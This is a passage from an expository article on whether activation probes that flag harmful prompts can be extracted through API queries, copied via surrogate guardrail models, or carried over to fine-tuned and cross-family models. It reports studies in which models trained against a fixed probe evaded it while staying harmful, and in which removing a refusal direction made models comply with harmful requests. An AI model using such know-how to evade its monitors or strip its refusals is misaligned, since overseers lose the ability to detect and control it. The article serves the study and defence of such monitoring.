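Only averaging the token scores keeps the equations linear. The average of the scores w·x is the dot product of w and the average activation, so d + 1 averaged scores still determine w and b if the average activations are independent. A maximum gives the score of one token but doesn't identify the token. If the first token's score rose from −3 to −1, the mean would rise to 1.33 but the MultiMax result would stay at 4. With attention, the token weights depend on a second unknown vector, so the equations are no longer linear.

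The probe that Google DeepMind selected for further tests combines two of these designs. It takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. A small neural network transforms the activations before they reach the probe's heads. There are ten heads by default, each with one vector for scoring and another for weighting, so the probe has no single w to recover. Google DeepMind also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, so an outsider with the same design and data could still end up with different weights.

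All of this was meant to improve accuracy, not secrecy. A few high-scoring tokens barely affect the mean in a very long prompt, so the mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks in such prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%.

The paper also tests a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. In one setting, it passed on 8% of requests. Because the language model decides the cases near the probe's boundary, an outsider trying to locate that boundary could end up mapping the language model's judgement instead. Google DeepMind reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, though those probes may not match any one of the tested designs.

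### When the service shows little or nothing

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a study of copying neural networks from their answers, distinguishes five kinds of output: the predicted label, the label with its probability, the few highest probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw scores behind them. A language model with a probe has two separate outputs, the model's words and the probe's alarm, and a service can return one in detail while withholding the other.

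A probe that only reads activations does not change what the model computes, so the model's words and probabilities would be the same for any w. Even with a perfect copy of the model, an outsider could only guess at the provider's w from knowing the task. To learn more, they would have to observe how the service reacts when the probe raises an alarm.

If the service blocks flagged requests, the user can see that a request was refused, but often can't tell whether the classifier was the cause. The model may have refused because of its own training, or another filter may have blocked the request. A distinctive error message would make the cause clear. If the service silently logs flagged requests instead, the user doesn't learn whether a request was flagged. A later suspension would reveal something, but the user would lose the account.

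### With the weights, nearly a regression

Suppose a company serves an open-weight model with a private linear probe and displays the probe's scores. An outsider can run the same model themselves and record the activation for each text they submit. In the four-point example, where the hidden probe has w = (1, −1) and b = −1, three texts are enough to recover the probe.

| Text | Activation, computed by the outsider | Score, shown by the service | What follows |
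|---|---|---|---|
| harmless A | (0, 0) | −1 | b = −1 |
| harmful C | (2, 0) | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| harmful D | (6, 4) | 1 | w₂ = −1 |

In d dimensions this takes d + 1 texts with independent activations, the same number as when the outsider could choose the vectors freely. If the service shows only verdicts, the outsider can fit a logistic regression to them. The fit will be most accurate along the directions in which activations vary most, which also tend to affect the verdicts most.

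More complicated pooling makes the probe harder to fit, but the outsider still knows every token's activation and can train a probe of the same design to match the service's answers. The exact query counts no longer apply, and the training may produce different weights that give similar verdicts. If the service shows no answers, the outsider has to supply their own labels, and the result is a new probe instead of a copy of the company's.

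### Without the weights, no fixed coordinates

Let A be any invertible d × d matrix. Imagine a second model whose activation for every text is x′ = Ax, with a probe whose weights are w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Its score is

w′·x′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w·x.

The offset b stays the same, so the two probes agree on every text. The rest of the second model can also undo the change. If the first model's next layer multiplies x by a matrix M, the second model multiplies x′ by MA⁻¹ and gets the same result. Both models then produce the same words, probabilities and alarms, so an outsider who sees only these can't tell which model they are querying or whether its probe's weights are w or w′.

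The two sets of weights can point in completely different directions. Suppose A reverses the sign of the second coordinate of each of the four points. The harmful point D moves from (6, 4) to (6, −4), and the probe's weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 1). Every score stays the same, but the two directions are perpendicular.

Carlini and colleagues prove that this freedom exists in realistic transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Without normalization layers, which rescale activations between steps, A can be any invertible matrix. With RMSNorm, a common type of normalization, A has to preserve lengths, as the sign reversal above does. LayerNorm, another type, also requires A to leave one particular direction unchanged, apart from its sign. Infinitely many matrices meet the requirements in each case.

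*All or None* (2024) gives a result in the other direction, for the activations just before the output. If two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and these activations span all d dimensions, an invertible matrix A relates one model's activations to the other's. The outsider's uncertainty about the coordinates at that layer is therefore limited to the choice of A.

Low-precision storage may offer a way around the proof. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits each weight to a small set of values. Carlini and colleagues point out that only one choice of coordinates would make all the recovered weights fit such a set. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, though particular cases may be easier.

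If the model is closed, an outsider may be able to copy the probe's classifications but can't aim for a high cosine similarity with w, because they don't know the axes. They would have no immediate use for w in the right coordinates anyway, since someone who can't read the activations can't add a vector to them either. Knowing w would become useful if the weights leaked, or if the outsider had a related model with nearly the same axes.

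### What queries have revealed about closed models

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract exact internal information from commercial language models through ordinary queries. A model computes its raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, by multiplying its final activation h by a projection matrix W. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but h has only a few thousand coordinates. Once an outsider has the complete logits for more prompts than h has coordinates, every new set of logits is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of prompts needed to reach that point reveals the model's width, which is the number of coordinates in h. The outsider can also use the same data to recover W·G, where G is an unknown matrix, so the coordinate system the model uses for h is again unknown.

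OpenAI gave permission to test five of its models as they stood on January 1, 2024, and confirmed that all the recovered widths were exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding W·G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
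| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

These results would matter a good deal for a probe on the final layer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that an outsider can recover the final activation, up to an unknown linear transformation, from the log-probabilities of as many tokens as the model has dimensions. If a service also displayed the scores of a linear probe on that layer, the outsider could fit a regression from the recovered activations to the scores and predict every score without finding that transformation. But the Gemini probes use activations from a middle layer. Several nonlinear layers lie between it and the output, so a linear function of the middle activation is generally not a linear function of the final one.

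The attack relied on users being able to see log-probabilities and to raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most providers no longer let users adjust the odds, and show log-probabilities only for the tokens the model produces.

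Some newer models don't show even log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page states that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. On the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for GPT-5 models that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The user who posted *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get them from those two models with reasoning switched off.

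Google gave users access to log-probabilities and then seems to have restricted it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Google's cloud platform would return them for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A later forum post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, shows Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro rejecting requests for them. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash still did. These user reports don't show whether Google meant the change to be permanent.

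Restricting access has made the attack far more expensive and less exact. Ellis and colleagues estimated the widths of 32 open-weight models using one log-probability per token and the time the service takes to reply. Their average error was 23%, and they got four widths exactly right. Their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average for models with more than three billion parameters. The width estimates typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier attack needed. That many tokens would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. The newer attack also yields none of the model's weights.

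### Copying the outputs without the layers

A different line of work tries to learn everything a model would write, without reconstructing how it computes it. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, consider a huge table. Each row is a possible opening h. Each column is a possible continuation f followed by a next token y. The entry is the log-probability of y after h and f, minus the average over all tokens. The model has logit rank d if d numbers for each row and d for each column reproduce the whole table:

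L(h, f, y) = φ(h)·ψ(f, y).

The d numbers in φ(h) then summarize everything about the opening that affects later text. If f is empty, the rank can't exceed the model's width by much, for the reason Carlini and colleagues exploited. With longer continuations, the architecture doesn't force the rank to be low, but experiments have found that it is approximately low in language models.

The theorem assumes an outsider who can submit any text and receive the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the table differs from one of rank d by ε on average, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a distribution over texts that is close to the model's and easy to sample from. The total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts) is at most roughly a polynomial in ε, d, the vocabulary size and the text length. Queries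 are essential because even models of rank 2 can encode problems that researchers believe are intractable to learn from samples alone.

The guarantee doesn't yet cover real models. Because the bound grows with the rank d, the theorem requires the error ε to shrink like 1/d^C for some large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, an open-weight model, Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of only about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times larger. Still, a simplified version of the algorithm produced readable text when run on a tiny model trained on children's stories.

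Even a full success would not by itself give the outsider an intermediate-layer probe. The algorithm learns a distribution over texts, which does not include the probe's alarm, and the numbers in φ(h) need not correspond to the activations at any layer. A property such as harmfulness may well affect what the model writes next, and if it does, φ(h) should contain some trace of it. But the theorem does not guarantee that the probe's score is a linear function of φ(h).

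Real services also reveal less than the theorem assumes. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much stays undetermined when a service shows only the top 20 tokens. For a small Qwen model, the distributions consistent with one answer could differ in total variation by an average of 0.908 if the service gave raw logits, or 0.176 if it gave actual probabilities.

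Hiding scores does little to stop someone from copying a model's skills. Nie and colleagues gave a model private training in mathematics and measured how much of the improvement a copy could acquire. Training the copy on the top-20 scores transferred 12% of the improvement, training on all the scores transferred 56%, and training on the model's written solutions transferred 96%. But the copy has its own activations, so a probe's weights for the original wouldn't automatically apply to it.

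### Probes on hidden layers

No one is known to have recovered the direction of a hidden-layer probe from a closed model by querying it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the final layer, because the layers before it are nonlinear. Older methods can reconstruct small networks layer by layer, but they rely on changing numerical inputs by tiny amounts, which a user can't do with tokens. They also can't handle attention or normalization, and they need more precise outputs than commercial services provide.

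Work on simpler networks still depends on extra access. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, several stages of the reconstruction use gradients, hidden activations or the true weights of earlier layers, none of which label queries return. The paper therefore calls its experiments "assisted extraction".

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), the closest result for closed systems, trains a surrogate to imitate the decisions of the safety filter around a language model, using only the inputs and outputs that a user can see. Such a surrogate can be an ordinary text classifier, so training it doesn't require access to the model's activations or knowledge of their coordinates. It does require decisions that the user can observe, which a probe that logs silently would not provide.

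## Does a direction still work after the model is fine-tuned, distilled or updated?

If a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the new weights closed, outsiders can find directions only in the base model. If those directions also work in the fine-tuned model, publishing them partly exposes that model too.

A direction found in a base model can usually still detect the same property in the model's successors. A probe trained on the base model tends to rank harmful requests above harmless ones about as well in them, although its alarm threshold often needs resetting and some kinds of fine-tuning break it. Using a direction to change what a successor does is less reliable.

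### Eight successors of four base models

In October 2026, Tsatsos published the most direct test of reading. It used four open base models, each with two successors. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made one by distillation, here meaning that it fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with R1, a stronger reasoning model. The base model's original developer had made the other by instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests as a chat assistant.

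Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "killing" a Python process and "killing" a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. The probe was then applied to the successors' activations without changing its weights, offset or scaling. Tsatsos also tested the probes on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench.

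| Base model | Successor | Turn of the safety direction | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
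| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The safety direction is the difference between the mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts. Probes trained on the base models lost almost no AUC on the successors, and how far the direction rotated did not predict the change in AUC. Several probes did better on the successor than on the base model. This is probably because the successors separate the two classes slightly better, since new probes trained on them beat the base models' own probes in all eight cases.

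The results don't rule out a loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the data are compatible with a loss of 0.045 on XSTest, and the true margin of error is wider because the tests share most of their training prompts.

### Why a turn of 35° costs so little

When a direction turns, the effect on a probe depends on which way the activations move. Suppose the four example texts have a third coordinate of zero, and the probe with w = (1, −1, 0) and b = −1 scores harmless texts −1 and harmful texts +1. If further training adds 1 to the third coordinate of both harmful texts, the difference in means turns by 27°, from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 1). Every score stays the same because the probe gives the third coordinate zero weight.

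If the training instead adds 1 to the second coordinate of the harmful texts, the difference in means becomes (2, 1, 0). This is also a 27° turn, but now the harmful scores fall from 1 to 0. The gap between the classes halves, and the harmful texts sit on the threshold, so they no longer raise an alarm.

Tsatsos calculated how a probe's separation of the classes would change if the only change were a turn in the line between the class averages, and if each class were normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. Let s be the distance between the averages divided by the spread. If the line turns by θ away from the probe's direction, the distance along that direction is multiplied by cos θ while the spread stays the same, so the separation falls from s to s cos θ.

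To compare this with the results, one has to convert AUC into separation. The score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one has an average of s and a standard deviation of √2, in units of the spread. The chance that this difference is positive is

AUC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new probe trained on the distilled model had an AUC of 0.881, which corresponds to a separation s of 1.67. The old probe's direction was 34.9° from the new one. The cosine of that angle is 0.82, so the predicted separation for the old probe would be 1.37, with an AUC of 0.83. This predicted loss is modest because the cosine falls slowly at first as the angle grows. The actual loss was even smaller, as the old probe had an AUC of 0.875, which corresponds to a separation of 1.63.

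For the four distilled models, cos θ was 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation. A natural explanation is that part of each turn was along directions that the probe ignores, like the change in the third coordinate. The evidence is only four averages with wide margins of error, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. The instruction-tuned models don't show it consistently, as the fraction their probes kept ranged from 0.07 below cos θ to 0.08 above it.

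Distillation seems to turn directions in general about as much as it turns the safety direction. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median, and they turned by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every model family.

Some training barely changes a model's internal directions. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined successors that other researchers had trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone, which rewards a model for good answers. Their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the safety direction turned by less than 3°. Tsatsos left these successors out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe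 survives change. The results do show that a successor can behave differently from its base while keeping almost the same directions. Heavier reinforcement learning might turn the directions further.

### What this means for a closed successor

Users of a closed successor can test prompts with a probe on the open base model and guess that a probe on the successor would flag the same ones. The AUCs alone don't show how well this would work, because two equally accurate probes can make mistakes on different prompts.

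The cosine similarity between the weights of the base model's probe and those of a probe trained on the distilled successor was 0.67 to 0.77, far above chance, which suggests considerable agreement. The models' underlying directions may agree more closely than this, since two probes trained on the same model can also differ.

A company can save effort by running a published base-model probe on its closed successor, but outsiders would then know the probe's direction w exactly and would only need to find the threshold.

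### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

These probes partly detect alarming wording. At their default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of "unsafe", the base models' probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of these harmless prompts.

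Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the characters of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and the text classifier had an AUC of 0.728. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. The Llama-3.1-8B probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03 on OR-Bench.

This makes the successful transfer less surprising. A prompt contains the same alarming words whichever model processes it, so a detector that relies partly on wording should be more likely to keep working when the model changes than one that depends on a subtler judgement. This reliance on wording is a weakness, and it also makes the probe easier for an outsider to imitate without any activations.

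### Thresholds carry over badly

An update can change which texts raise alarms without changing AUC. If it adds 2 to the first coordinate of all four example texts, the harmless scores rise from −1 to 1 and the harmful scores from 1 to 3. The harmful texts still score higher than the harmless ones, so AUC stays the same, but every harmless text now raises an alarm.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with publicly released updates. In the first phase, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, it doubled in two of nine and halved in one. The phases used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so we can't tell which of these caused the different results.

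In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, even though no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058. If the harmless scores are normally distributed, a 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and raising the scores by 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce that rise.

The provider can correct the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In the first phase, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The provider then needs to protect the stored prompts from tampering. When Shire and Kim let an attacker replace 1% of them with harmful prompts, the probes with the new thresholds flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

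An outsider with only the base model can't reset the threshold this way, because doing so requires the successor's activations. But if the service visibly blocks requests, the outsider can learn something about where the threshold lies from its responses.

### Fine-tuning that breaks probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much larger losses. Duan trained probes on two chat models, at six layers each, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, did so in 43% of cases, and applying LoRA to a quantized model did so in 54%.

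The result also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. These figures combine all the updates.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Share of cases with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Unsafe against safe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

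The most stable probe used XSTest, the set Tsatsos trained on, so Tsatsos's results may be more favourable than they would have been for other properties, although the OR-Bench tests did not show large losses either. The choice of layer may also matter, because Duan tested fixed layers throughout the network, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their 18 comparisons, also at a selected layer, and none of the probes counted as stale.

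*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes became clearly less accurate after fine-tuning on refusals, but not after quantization alone. The probes lost much less accuracy when they used an activation's similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts instead of its raw coordinates.

A model can still represent a property after an update has made the old probe for it stale. New probes trained on Duan's updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. So did realignment, which runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map between their activations. Duan tried realignment on 111 stale cases and counted a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. All 111 met this fairly lenient standard. In Shire and Kim's tests, realignment by a regularized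 linear regression preserved AUC, but the false-alarm rate was always off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

Both repairs favour the provider, who has the new model's activations. An outsider with only the base model can't tell how far the directions have moved or correct for the change.

### Training against a fixed probe

Ordinary updates move directions by accident, but developers can also train a model against a probe on purpose. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen fine-tuned two models that complied with harmful requests. They rewarded the models for activations that a probe classified as harmless, and penalised them for drifting too far from their original behaviour on ordinary tasks.

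When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon evaded it. The training loss fell to zero, so the probe no longer flagged their responses, but these stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless responses had shifted together, moving the harmful ones across the probe's boundary. Subtracting 2 from the first coordinate of each of the four points has the same effect. The harmful scores fall to −1 and the harmless ones to −3, so the probe flags none of them, although the classes are as far apart as before.

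The fixed probe failed on these models, but new probes trained on them still detected harmfulness, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

The researchers also tried updating the probe after every training step, so that the model couldn't evade it by shifting its activations. This made the responses less harmful. The updated probes turned by up to about 90° during training, and new probes still worked afterwards. The turn shows that a developer can move a model's activations far enough that a probe trained on the original model is a poor guide to the provider's current probe. It doesn't by itself show that the old direction has become useless, since two good detectors of the same property can be nearly perpendicular.

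### Sparse autoencoders moved from base to chat models

Whether SAEs transfer matters even to someone who doesn't yet know which direction they want. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. A recovery of 100% means no loss of performance, and 0% means the reconstructions are no better than setting the activations to zero.

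Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether SAEs trained on a base model work on its chat version, using three pairs of models. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the prediction loss was 1.70 with the original activations, 10.37 when they were replaced with zeros, and 1.80 when they were replaced with the base model SAE's reconstructions. The base SAE therefore recovered (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%, of the increase in loss caused by zeroing, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAE explained less of the activations' variance (61% compared with 69%), but the part it missed hardly affected the model's predictions.

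The transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for Gemma v1 2B, where recovery was only 25%. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models. Even where the transfer worked, the SAEs could not reconstruct a few very large activations, mostly at the start of a text. These were under 1% of the total, and the main results exclude them. Training the Mistral-7B SAE on another five million tokens fixed the problem, compared with 800 million for training an SAE from scratch.

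Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended the comparison to six pairs from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Base SAEs did 7 to 8% worse on chat models: switching to chat text made them about 5% worse, and switching models added only 2 to 3%.

However, the same features did not always respond to the same text. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the directions are still useful after fine-tuning but activate in different contexts. A published label such as "active on harmful requests" may therefore be wrong for the chat model, even if the SAE reconstructs its activations well.

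Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, found a similar result in Dream-7B, except at the deepest layer tested. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions worked almost equally well in the instruction-tuned model. At the deepest layer, the base SAE caused a much larger loss, especially on the model's own responses to instructions. Tsatsos found no comparable drop when reading the safety direction, where using the base model's difference in means as a detector lowered AUC by at most 0.030 at any layer.

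### Writing to a fine-tuned model

Changing a model's activations along a direction matters mainly for open successors and for closed ones whose weights leak. It is a harder test of transfer than reading the direction, because the successor must still represent the property along it and the later layers must still respond to it in the same way.

Post-training can change that response. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, across three model families. Models trained on examples that included reasoning to justify the decision computed refusal differently from the others. Steering refusal was also more reliable in some architectures than in others. A probe for harmful requests might work in all of these models even if a refusal direction works in only some.

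Galichin and colleagues show the gap between reading and writing within one pair of models, the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Using a single SAE trained on the base model, they selected the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests, once from the base model's activations and once from the chat model's. The two sets shared only five features. The researchers then combined each set into an approximation of the chat model's refusal direction and tested both approximations on the chat model.

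| Where they selected the features | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combination | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before these changes, the chat model responded safely to nearly all of the harmful requests. The base model's SAE already contained directions that could control refusal, but selecting them required activations from the chat model. Someone with a published base SAE and no access to the chat model would therefore have candidate directions but no good way to choose among them.

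Steering vectors for mathematical reasoning kept part of their effect when moved between related models, according to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). Vectors trained on instruction-tuned models gave the base models 28 to 38% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors produced. Vectors from a specialized mathematics model gave 32% in one model family and 74% in another.

Further training can also undo the effect of using a direction to change a model's behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to remove the refusal direction, which lowered their average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then trained the models further on ordinary data. After supervised fine-tuning, in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. After reinforcement learning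 from human feedback, which rewards responses that a model of human preferences rates highly, it was 7%. The two methods used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that one generally undoes the edit more than the other.

The fine-tuning did not restore the removed direction. It reversed at most 0.79% of the change to the weights, even in models that had largely gone back to refusing. Glass and colleagues conclude that these models refused through some other mechanism. They suspect that removing the original direction again would have little effect, but did not test this.

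In a related test from the September 2026 study of training against probes, removing the refusal direction from the standard Llama 3 8B chat model raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained against continuously updated probes, the same kind of removal changed the score by no more than 0.07. Those models almost never refused outright, so there was little refusal to remove. Instead, they reinterpreted a request about a bomb as one for a recipe, or produced disrupted text.

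## Can a direction be carried over to a model from another family?

Models from different families don't come from a shared base model, so nothing aligns the axes of their activations. The first coordinate of a Llama activation has no connection to the first coordinate of a Gemma activation, and the two models may have different numbers of coordinates. The same problem arises between two models with the same architecture trained from different random starting points. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one such model reconstructed the other's activations worse than predicting their average would. After a single rotation of the activations, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of their variance in Pythia, a family of small open models.

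The two copies had learned much the same features in different coordinates. If this also holds across families, someone who can fit the rotation between two models' coordinates can move a published direction from one model to the other. Transferred directions work well for detecting properties of a prompt, but the evidence on whether they can change a model's behaviour is mixed.

### Fitting the rotation

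Take a few hundred ordinary sentences and run each one through both models. Record one activation per sentence at a similar relative depth, such as 60% of the way through the layers, and subtract each model's average. Sentence i now has an activation aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B. Then find the matrix R that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

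The condition RᵀR = I allows R to rotate or mirror the space but not to stretch it. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Because R preserves lengths,

‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖² = ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖² − 2bᵢ·Raᵢ,

and only the last term depends on R. The best R therefore maximises the sum of bᵢ·Raᵢ. To find it, compute M = Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ, a table of how each coordinate in B varies with each coordinate in A. The singular value decomposition writes this table as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has numbers σₖ ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum to maximise is then σ₁ times the first diagonal entry of UᵀRV, plus σ₂ times the second, and so on. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when UᵀRV is the identity, which gives

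R = UVᵀ.

A direction v in model A becomes Rv in model B. Nobody has to label any of the sentences.

Suppose both models have two dimensions and the averages are already zero.

| Neutral sentence | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Here M has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0). Its decomposition has V = I, σ₁ = 8, σ₂ = 2, and U with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R therefore equals U, a quarter turn anticlockwise. It turns the four-point example's probe weights, (1, −1), into (1, 1).

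If the four labelled texts rotate in the same way, harmful text C moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and harmless text B from (4, 4) to (−4, 4). The rotated probe gives them scores of 2 and 0 before the offset, as in model A. The unrotated weights (1, −1) would give an AUC of 0.25 in model B, which is worse than guessing.

Real activations never match this neatly. If model B has fewer dimensions than model A, R can't preserve every length. The centred activations from 600 sentences also span at most 599 dimensions, so R discards any part of a direction that lies outside those dimensions.

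### Six models, thirty transfers

The largest test of this method for probes is *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, November 2026). It covers six open models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Alpman and Altun transferred probes from each model to every other, which gives 30 directed pairs. They fitted each rotation on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set, and tested four core tasks. The probe was the difference in means.

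The table compares the transferred probe with the same kind of probe trained on the target model. "Share kept" is the share of the AUC above 0.5 that remained after the transfer. The AUCs are medians over the first 12 pairs tested.

| Task | Target's own AUC | Transferred AUC | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
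| Unsafe or safe prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard or easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True or false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

On the three tasks about a property of the prompt, the transferred probe kept 94 to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC. It kept less on truthfulness, where the result also depended more on the layer. When Alpman and Altun took activations from halfway through the models instead of at 60% of their depth, the share kept on TruthfulQA fell to 59%.

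The probes detected more than suspicious vocabulary. In the data sets for harmful requests and for mathematics, the classes were matched for length. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful and harmless requests, a transferred logistic probe had an AUC of 0.95, while two text-only classifiers had 0.76. Alpman and Altun also wrote 100 harmless prompts containing alarming words. The two text classifiers flagged 22% and 43% of these prompts, and the transferred probe flagged none.

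Logistic regression usually gives a better probe within one model, but it often transferred worse than the difference in means. Its AUC after transfer was 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on MATH-500, compared with 0.97 and 0.78 for the difference in means. Logistic regression can put weight on directions along which activations vary little, and these directions match poorly between models. More training data can make this worse by fitting the probe to details specific to the source model. For a TruthfulQA probe that also used such directions, going from 30 labelled examples to 300 raised the AUC in the source model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it in the target model from 0.72 to 0.62.

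How much a published probe exposes other models depends on how its direction was found. The probe that works best on one model may work poorly on another, while the difference in means, a cruder method, gives a direction that carries over.

### What a transferred probe is worth in labels

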